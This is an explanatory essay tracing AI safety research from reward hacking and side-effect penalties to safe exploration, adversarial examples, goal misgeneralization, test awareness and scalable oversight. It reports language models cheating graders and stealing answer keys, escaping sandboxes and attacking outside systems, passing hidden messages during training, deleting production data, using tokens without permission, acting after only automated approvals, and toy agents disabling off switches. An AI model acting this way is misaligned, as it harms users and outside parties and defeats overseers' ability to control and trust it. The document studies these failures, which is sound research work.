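Joar Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into mathematics in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Take a true reward and a proxy, the stand-in on which the agent trains. Write J(π) for the expected total of the true reward under a policy π, and J′(π) for the expected total of the proxy. The pair is hackable if the agent has two policies available, π₁ and π₂, such that

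J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁).

Moving from the first policy to the second improves the score but makes the outcome worse. For example, switching from cleaning to covering the camera raises the score from 5 to 9.5 but lowers the value of the outcome from 5 to −0.5.

The main theorem is discouraging. Suppose the agent can adjust its behaviour by small degrees in every direction, as it can when it is free to choose actions with any probabilities. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it rates every policy the same. This is because the expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two rewards use genuinely different weights, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other.

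The theorem doesn't show that training will find the bad policy or that the damage will be large. Two rewards count as hackable even if they conflict only slightly, over two mediocre policies. Some imperfect proxies are also safe if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from. For example, a robot with three fixed cleaning routines and no arm can't cover its camera. A more capable agent has more policies to choose from, so a reward that was safe for a weaker agent may be unsafe for it. This is a modest, provable version of one of Bostrom's warnings.

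By 2025, reward hacking was becoming an ordinary part of coursework. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course on Markov decision processes, introduces it with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The tests are a proxy for working code, and models have found many ways to pass them without writing working code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates leading models, describes models from several developers exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the task set-up. When METR's staff asked about this behaviour, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users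 didn't want it.

METR also tried changing the instructions, and Rogero reproduces the rates. The models hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 80% of the time with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate fell only to 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and also with a claim that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. When the models were told to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. Unlike the boat that circles for power-ups, which has no concept of what a race is for, these models could state what people wanted and still did something else. The 2016 definition had omitted this part of perverse instantiation, which appeared in commercial products nine years later.

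The cases from 2026 are more elaborate. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one coding test, using various methods to steal the grading material. Anthropic found that the same model, while answering hard research questions, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it.

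In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. For more than two months before that, models in training had exploited an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages to one another, and later had administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered the exploitation only when the system crashed. It removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

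Rogero works for the institute that Yudkowsky founded and chose the cases to make a point, but most of them come from the developers and evaluators themselves. Amodei and colleagues had expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, but the review reports mixed evidence. Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. A second group found the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and a third found less hacking in more capable models. The hacks have clearly become more sophisticated, but whether more capable models hack more often seems to depend on the test.

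The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Researchers at Transluce, another evaluator, looked through records of people using coding agents for real work. They found that agents frequently overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of the records contained a severe case.

Models trained to catch misbehaviour have also hacked their rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to train a model to investigate other models. At first they rewarded it either for the alarm its findings caused, which taught it to manufacture alarming findings, or for identifying a hidden behaviour, which taught it to assert conclusions it hadn't established. Basing the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model was more robust. They also had to include harmless models among the targets to keep false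 accusations rare.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Until 2025, people could regard reward hacking as an expensive nuisance confined to the task at hand, and not as a sign that a model was likely to do something much worse elsewhere.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that reward hacking can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. They trained a model on documents about reward hacking, then used reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research, none of which the model had been trained to do. Further training on human feedback stopped the bad behaviour in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks.

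A countermeasure called "inoculation prompting" worked surprisingly well. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions instead of defying them. Nobody understands well why this helps, and it has known gaps. Penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating is riskier, because the model can learn to hide that reasoning and keep cheating.

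Other groups have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom looked for the effect outside a company's production training and found some misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, without special documents, sometimes found new hacks in new environments but did not become more broadly misaligned. The documents may therefore account for part of Anthropic's result.

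Anthropic researchers returned to the question in August 2026 with a much larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable, to approximate what a normal training run would produce if the company had not worked to prevent hacking. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, even after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

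Qi and colleagues conclude from this comparison only that reward hacking is a plausible cause of the real attacks earlier that summer. The model appeared aligned in tests that had no evident grader, or in which no misbehaviour would earn a high score. The researchers saw no self-preservation or sabotage of research, although sabotage had been among the findings in 2025.

### Agents that model their graders

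In 2016, Amodei and colleagues briefly considered an agent that takes account of the people watching it. Their cleaning robot might hide so that nobody could show it new messes. They also proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose an agent that exploited them, and warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize and avoid them. But the experiment they suggested for reward hacking was a "delusion box", in which an agent can distort its own perceptions, and it included no overseer. Agents of the time could not have represented an overseer, so experiments on them could not test this part of the original argument.

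Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, have developed a way to measure reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

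Good behaviour therefore can't show which kind of model it comes from. Simply telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work either, because models often recognise the statement as a test, much as an agent might see through a trip wire. The researchers changed the models' beliefs instead. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader prefers a feature f and some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For a second copy they swapped the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

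(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

A model that cares only about the other authority gets a negative number, and a model that ignores both gets zero.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

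| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed otherwise. The same trend appeared with harmless questions of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, but the models' responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. As a check, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

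These are unreleased versions of one model, tested mainly on code. The invented documents also had effects of their own. In the earlier version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps by making honesty more prominent. One attempt to replicate the main finding has already failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the same kind of test during a course on AI safety, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't produce reward-seeking in every model, and researchers don't yet know what determines whether it does.

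One approach uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how the average level of a trait changes between generations. Its main term is the covariance of the trait with reproductive success, divided by average success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts average 9 points while the rest average 5, for an overall average of 5.8. If an update reweights attempts in proportion to reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (9 − 5) / 5.8, or about 11 percentage points, to 31%, even if the grader never rewards the thinking itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small artificial policy, where traits that correlated with reward spread and traits with a negative correlation declined.

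Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes thinking about reward dominant, even if it starts out very rare. If that holds for real models, it creates a difficulty for developers, because varied training is the standard remedy for goal misgeneralization. Putting the coin in different places teaches an agent to pursue the coin, but training on a much wider range of tasks may teach it to think about how it will be graded.

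From the start, the machine learning version of the case covered machines that pursue their objectives too literally. It also named wireheading, but researchers couldn't yet test it on anything that resembled Bostrom's planner. It took a decade, and much more capable models, before they could experiment on machines that reason about their overseers. There is still little evidence of AIs with ambitions that outlast the task. The model that Qi and colleagues trained sought a high score on its current task, and they found no sign that it sought reward beyond that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against treating this as the only possibility, since similar motives are about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, an AI might seek its grader's approval only to avoid being modified until it no longer needs that approval. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish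 such an AI from one that seeks the score for its own sake.

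## Side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift

Three problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concern agents that may do their job and still cause harm, unlike reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing its job. These agents may damage things that the reward function leaves out, make a dangerous mistake while learning, or apply learned behavior in a setting where it doesn't fit. Researchers could define and measure all three problems, mostly by setting aside the part of the original AI risk argument in which a machine understands its overseers and plans around them.

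### Putting a price on side effects

A delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for every step. The route through a vase takes 2 steps and earns 8 points, while the route around it takes 6 steps and earns 4. Because the reward function has no term for the vase, the robot breaks it. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, and any penalty above 4 makes the robot go around.

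A designer won't think of every possible side effect, such as a shorted socket or a damaged wall. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, reusable across tasks. They expected unplanned changes to do more harm than good, since people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave such penalties a common form. At each step the agent receives

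r − β · d(s; b),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the price. A price is more flexible than a ban. Nobody can make an omelette without irreversibly breaking eggs, so a robot that must never do anything irreversible can't cook one. A robot that pays for breakages will still make the omelette if the reward is large enough. The designer has to choose b and d, and both choices turned out to be harder than they look.

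### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the world as it was when the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Because eating sushi is irreversible, agents penalised for any loss of options compared with the starting state took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. The penalty caused this misbehaviour, since an agent without one mostly left the dish alone.

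A better baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem when a robot earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. In the experiments, several agents collected the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, gave a similar example in a 2021 interview, in which a machine cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

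Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, a baseline called stepwise inaction. The robot is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when the rescue happens. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so breaking it would bring a new penalty.

Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. A robot that sets a vase on a moving belt has changed very little so far, so the calculation has to project two futures, one with the action and one without it. Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash and spill any coffee in the car, so the robot isn't penalized for spilling it. Filan raised another case, from later work by Krakovna, in which a robot opens a door and the wind will wreck the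 room unless the robot closes it again. Closing the door now counts as a change to what would happen by default, so the robot has a reason to leave it open. Alex Turner replied that the baseline doesn't distinguish the wind from a person reacting to what the robot did, and knew of no clean way to separate them.

### How much has changed?

The simplest measure of change is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for breaking one vase and the same penalty for breaking a hundred, so after the first the rest are free. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts the options that the agent has closed off:

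d(s; b) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

In the basic version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A room with two vases and ten places for the robot to stand has 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states, since each vase is either whole or broken. While both vases are whole, the robot can reach all 40, because it could break them later. After it breaks one, it can reach only 20, so d is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 10, and d is 0.75. The delivery robot gains 4 points by going through a vase, so any β above 8 makes it go around. Breaking the second vase adds only 0.25 to d, though the owner may value both vases equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

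Turner and colleagues counted goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its task. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the best total score the agent could get on goal i if it takes action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

which the designer scales, multiplies by a factor λ and subtracts from the reward. This is attainable utility preservation. Surprisingly, the extra goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In the experiments they were random numbers attached to states, and five such goals were enough in a small grid. The explanation is that abilities tend to go together. A robot that has smashed the factory's equipment is worse at almost any job, including the one its designers meant to give it. By keeping its options open for arbitrary goals, the agent usually keeps them open for the right one, which nobody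 has written down.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which brings it close to the original argument. Avoiding shutdown helps with nearly every goal, as it did for Omohundro's chess robot, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from hiding from the technicians. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent with a world in which it never acted, the versions that penalised only losses disabled an off switch, while most versions that penalised change in either direction left it alone. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to improvements that people would welcome.

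Turner's simplest agent still failed a test with an off switch. It had two steps to disable the switch. In the penalty calculation, an agent that did nothing now could still disable the switch a step later, so disabling it at once counted as a change of 1 point, on a scale where staying on forever is worth 250 points. Comparing futures several steps ahead makes the penalty much larger.

So impact penalties preserved more of the original argument than the vase suggests. They also led Turner to a formal measure of power, and the method became a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But the mathematics leaves out any doubt about the agent itself, because it assumes that the trained agent pursues the formula its designers wrote, penalty included. By the 2021 interview, Turner had become less hopeful about impact penalties for very capable AI,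 partly for this reason and partly because of competition. Since λ sets how tightly a system is limited, companies gain by lowering it, and it takes only one of them to lower it too far.

The exact version of relative reachability also can't be computed outside toy worlds, because it compares every state with every other. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents by replacing the scores on extra goals with the judgments of several overseers.

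### Unwanted actions by AI agents

AI agents that send email, edit code and run commands now cause side effects in ordinary use. In 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS along with its backup. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) mentions both cases. Researchers who test such agents mostly check whether the user authorised each action, rather than trying to calculate how much of the world has changed.

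*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) formalizes the idea simply. Each of its 201 office tasks lists the permitted changes to emails, calendars and support tickets. A program records every change the agent makes, and any change not on the list counts as collateral damage. If the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, an agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket has overstepped. If the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and two emails match, the agent should ask which one.

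Eleven leading models of early 2026 caused collateral damage in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, although they completed similar shares of the tasks. Most cases came from ambiguous requests, where models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite an instruction to ask. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised action. These figures don't measure severity, since a stray comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong company. The penalties of 2018 and 2019, by contrast, measured the size of a change but not whether anyone had asked for it.

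Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on 500 harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Claude Code deleted all five, including the only copy of a set of production credentials, and two of the other three products tested also destroyed the credentials file. Every request came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user consented to. On one set of paired requests, Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time without that statement and never with it.

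The software around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, but in up to 27.7% inside a more permissive product. These side effects therefore depend partly on product design, and a company can reduce them without retraining its model. Later tests look for cases where the agent finishes the task but does harm along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) builds on existing tasks to check for such harm automatically.

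Developers run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task can be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, using simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra. In one case, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and GPT-6 Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read messages, with no sign that anyone had permitted this.

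OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. The vase problem has the same structure. The UK AI Security Institute found an example when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

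The delivery robot doesn't know that anyone values vases. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings indicates it is aware of transgressing when it does this. This behavior is closer to that of Bostrom's machine, which knows what people want and does something else.

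### Safe exploration

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trying things, often by choosing a random action on a fixed share of steps. Suppose an agent has five possible actions, one of which is to put a wet mop in an electrical socket, and it chooses at random on a tenth of its steps. Even if it never chooses that action otherwise, it has a 2% chance of disaster at every step beside a socket, and an 87% chance of at least one disaster in 100 such steps. In a video game the agent would only lose some points, but a real robot may not get another attempt.

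A little knowledge is often enough to avoid the danger. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers, who needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers could already program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, but such rules work only if few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Other methods included learning from expert demonstrations, practising in simulation, and exploring only where a trusted policy could still recover. Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of their problems. Restating AI risk in these terms gave a new purpose to a field that had developed without any concern about superintelligence.

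The usual formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost function to the reward function, and the agent has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward under the policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is a limit that the designer sets.

In a variant of the delivery robot example, the fast route passes beside the vase, and the robot knocks it over on one trip in ten. The designer allows one broken vase per hundred trips. The robot can then take the fast route on a tenth of its trips, for an average of 4.4 points per trip. Many algorithms find such a policy by subtracting a penalty for each breakage and raising the penalty as long as the robot exceeds the limit. Here the penalty settles at 40 points, where the fast route's expected value, 8 − 0.1 × 40, equals the slow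 route's 4 points.

If the designer sets a limit on breakages, they don't have to guess the right penalty, and the limit still holds when the rest of the reward changes. A fixed penalty can stop working. In the original example, where the fast route always breaks the vase, a penalty of 5 points makes the robot go around it. If the company doubles the points deducted per step, the fast route becomes worth 8 points more than the slow one before the penalty, and the robot goes back to breaking vases.

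Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei turned this into a benchmark at OpenAI with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach and released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots press buttons, push boxes and reach goals among hazards and fragile objects. Its 18 standard environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The simulator reports the reward for the task separately from the cost, which measures unsafe behavior. Ordinary algorithms earned high rewards but also incurred high costs. Simple methods with an adjustable penalty kept costs within the limit more reliably than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate algorithm designed for the purpose.

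An agent that meets the limit at the end of training may have broken many vases along the way. Ray and colleagues therefore also recorded costs over the whole of training, which measures safe exploration more faithfully. But someone still has to write the cost function, and they can't include a hazard they haven't thought of. Turner and colleagues add that if the objective itself is wrong, safe exploration methods can still produce an arbitrarily bad policy. The original argument was hardly about exploration. Bostrom's paperclip machine expects to succeed when it stops its overseers from interfering, so it isn't experimenting.

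Language-model agents change the problem of safe exploration because they begin with knowledge of which actions are dangerous. A model trained on most of the public internet knows what a delete command does before it first runs one. Much of its trial and error then takes place on isolated computers, roughly as Amodei and colleagues recommended for robots. The danger now is that a model will reach systems outside that isolated environment. After its models attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened the isolation, extended monitoring to all tool use by its strongest models, including in training, and paused work that did not comply.

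In use, every customer's files are new to the agent, and it may get only one attempt. The common safeguard, another idea from the 2016 list, is to have the agent ask a person first. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when they must pause for approval, for example before a purchase. In the simulated workplaces, this policy cut the rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Asking helps only if the agent waits for an answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

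### Distributional shift and small perturbations

Distributional shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs a system was trained on, p₀, and the distribution it meets in use, p*. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well on p* and detects when it is performing badly. A cleaning robot trained without examples of pets may try to wash one with soap. It would do less damage if it detected that the pet was unfamiliar and called someone.

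Statisticians had a partial solution for the case where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. The engineer weights each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), the probability of that input in use divided by its probability in training. Suppose a speech recogniser makes errors on 2% of quiet recordings and 20% of noisy ones. If 90% of the training recordings are quiet, its average error in training is 3.8%. If half the recordings are noisy in use, its error rises to 11%. Weighting each noisy training example by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each quiet one by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 gives the same 11%. But if the training data contained no noisy recordings, their weight would be infinite and the method couldn't be used. Engineers also can't test whether the right answers have stayed the same without labelled data from the new setting, so the method may fail without anyone noticing.

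Most of the research went to a more dramatic kind of shift, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier. Researchers including Christian Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow discovered such images in 2013 and 2014. In the best-known example, a classifier labeled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow's explanation was that many small changes add up. For example, a score might sum 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.01 in size. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by about 15, though no single pixel looks different.

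This led to a precisely defined contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker looks for a change δ that maximises the network's loss L(f(x + δ), y) while altering no pixel by more than ε. The defender tries to keep accuracy high against the worst δ. Shared image sets and an agreed ε made this a benchmark, and researchers wrote thousands of papers on the topic.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued that this toy problem had replaced the real one. Papers often cited the security of real systems as their motivation, but few described a situation in which an attacker would be limited to tiny changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter can choose any image and alter it visibly.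 If a classifier errs on 1% of ordinary pictures, an attacker can also find plenty of errors to exploit without altering anything. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start from real attackers' goals and abilities.

That criticism is a warning for the whole strategy of restating AI risk as machine learning problems. Work on small perturbations had a formula, a benchmark and steady progress, all of which earn academic respect, but it was still possible to doubt that it made any deployed system safer. It was also only loosely related to the original argument for AI risk. The closest link is learned rewards, where the agent searches for inputs that fool the network scoring it and is not limited to changes smaller than ε.

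Tests of language models have since moved towards what Gilmer and colleagues asked for. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an agent will obey them, and can write anything. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 such attacks against OpenAI's models, with aims such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra.

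### Goal misgeneralization

A system can also fail under distributional shift while remaining competent. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered a neural network that training has turned into a planner with its own objective. They called the problem of making that objective match the training objective "inner alignment." The idea was influential among people who worried about existential risk, but it was hard to study because nobody could examine a trained network and show such an objective inside it.

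Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues found a version of the problem that they could test. They first circulated the work in 2021 under the name "objective robustness" and published it in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They described the failure only in terms of behaviour, as an agent that keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In their main experiment, in the video game CoinRun, the agent learned to run right and so ran past the coin when it was moved. It still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies on the way, which matters because a clumsier agent would have crashed without revealing anything about its goal.

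In the training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are equal for everything the agent does, so training on those levels cannot favour one over the other. Only a level where the two rewards differ can show which the agent has learned to pursue. In another experiment, the agent opened chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it collected more than it could use, because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

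Peer reviewers could accept this without believing that the network contained a planner. The experiment shows that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended goal, which many people had found hard to believe in the abstract. The problem also looked manageable, because moving the coin in a small share of training levels greatly reduced it.

The CoinRun experiment doesn't cover deceptive alignment, the case that most worried Hubinger and colleagues, in which a system behaves well in training because it expects to be tested and changed if it doesn't. Under their three conditions, the system must care about something beyond the current round of training, understand that training is selecting its behaviour, and expect that selection to end. The CoinRun agent meets none of them. Moving the coin exposes its mistake, but a deceptive system would fetch the coin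 wherever the testers put it. The shift that matters for such a system is from being tested to not being tested, and testers can't easily reproduce a situation in which it isn't being tested.

### Models that recognise tests

Leading models now often recognise tests. Anthropic found in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested but did not always say so, which means that counting mentions in the written reasoning misses some of this awareness. The UK AI Security Institute measures models' ability to tell tests from real use separately, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports this for four models.

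This weakens the evidence from good results. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also remarked on being tested in about half of the samples when it reasoned at greatest length. Apollo, which had only a few days for the tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

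A model may recognise a test without behaving any better because of it. To check whether recognising tests explained GPT-6 Astra's improvement over its predecessor, OpenAI discarded every replayed coding task in which either model mentioned a test. GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, which suggests that it didn't improve mainly by behaving better when it recognised a test. The check can't detect awareness that the models left out of their written reasoning.

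Mistaking a real environment for a simulation is also dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted beyond their authorised scope. If a model misbehaves only when it believes nothing is real, its conduct in simulations is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere, but it can be wrong about what is real.

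## Scalable supervision

Testers can only catch misbehaviour that they recognise. The original argument about AI risk raised a harder case, a machine so much cleverer than people that nobody can judge its work. I. J. Good hoped that such a machine would explain how to keep it under control, but people who can't follow its reasoning couldn't check the explanation either.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated this worry as a problem of limited time for evaluation. Ideally, the office-cleaning robot's reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that after every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can score well on both signals by sweeping the mess under a rug.

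### True rewards on a few attempts

Amodei and colleagues proposed studying the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times and sees its true reward on only a small fraction of these attempts, or episodes, but its final score depends on all of them. If a robot cleans 1,000 offices in training, and its user has 30 hours for inspections that take three hours each, the robot sees its true reward for only ten offices.

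The baseline is to ignore the other 990 episodes and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the ten, which generally makes learning very slow. A better agent would use the ten inspections to find out which easily observed signals predict the true reward, then use those signals to estimate its reward in the other 990 offices. It might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide, and later that visible dirt is one it can check more easily. The inspected episodes can be a random sample, or the agent can be allowed to request the inspections that would teach it most. Amodei and colleagues hoped that this set-up would encourage the agent to be open, because hiding a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward, which the agent needs in order to learn.

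"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole with rewards on a random 10% of episodes, then moving to Atari video games. The agent would see its real score only a few times and otherwise rely on the score shown on the screen. It might ask how many points it got for blowing up an enemy ship, then ask about a bigger ship, and work out the rest of the scoring from the answers. Researchers could make the task harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one.

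This assumes that somebody can supply the true reward when asked. More inspectors would solve the robot's problem, but they wouldn't help if none of them could understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the 2016 definition with one from 2022. The first concerns limited amounts of human oversight. The second concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which brought the original worry back into the definition.

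### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and Amodei put a version of the 2016 idea into practice a year later, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without giving them access to the true reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase a predicted reward.
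2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusted its predictions to fit the person's choices.

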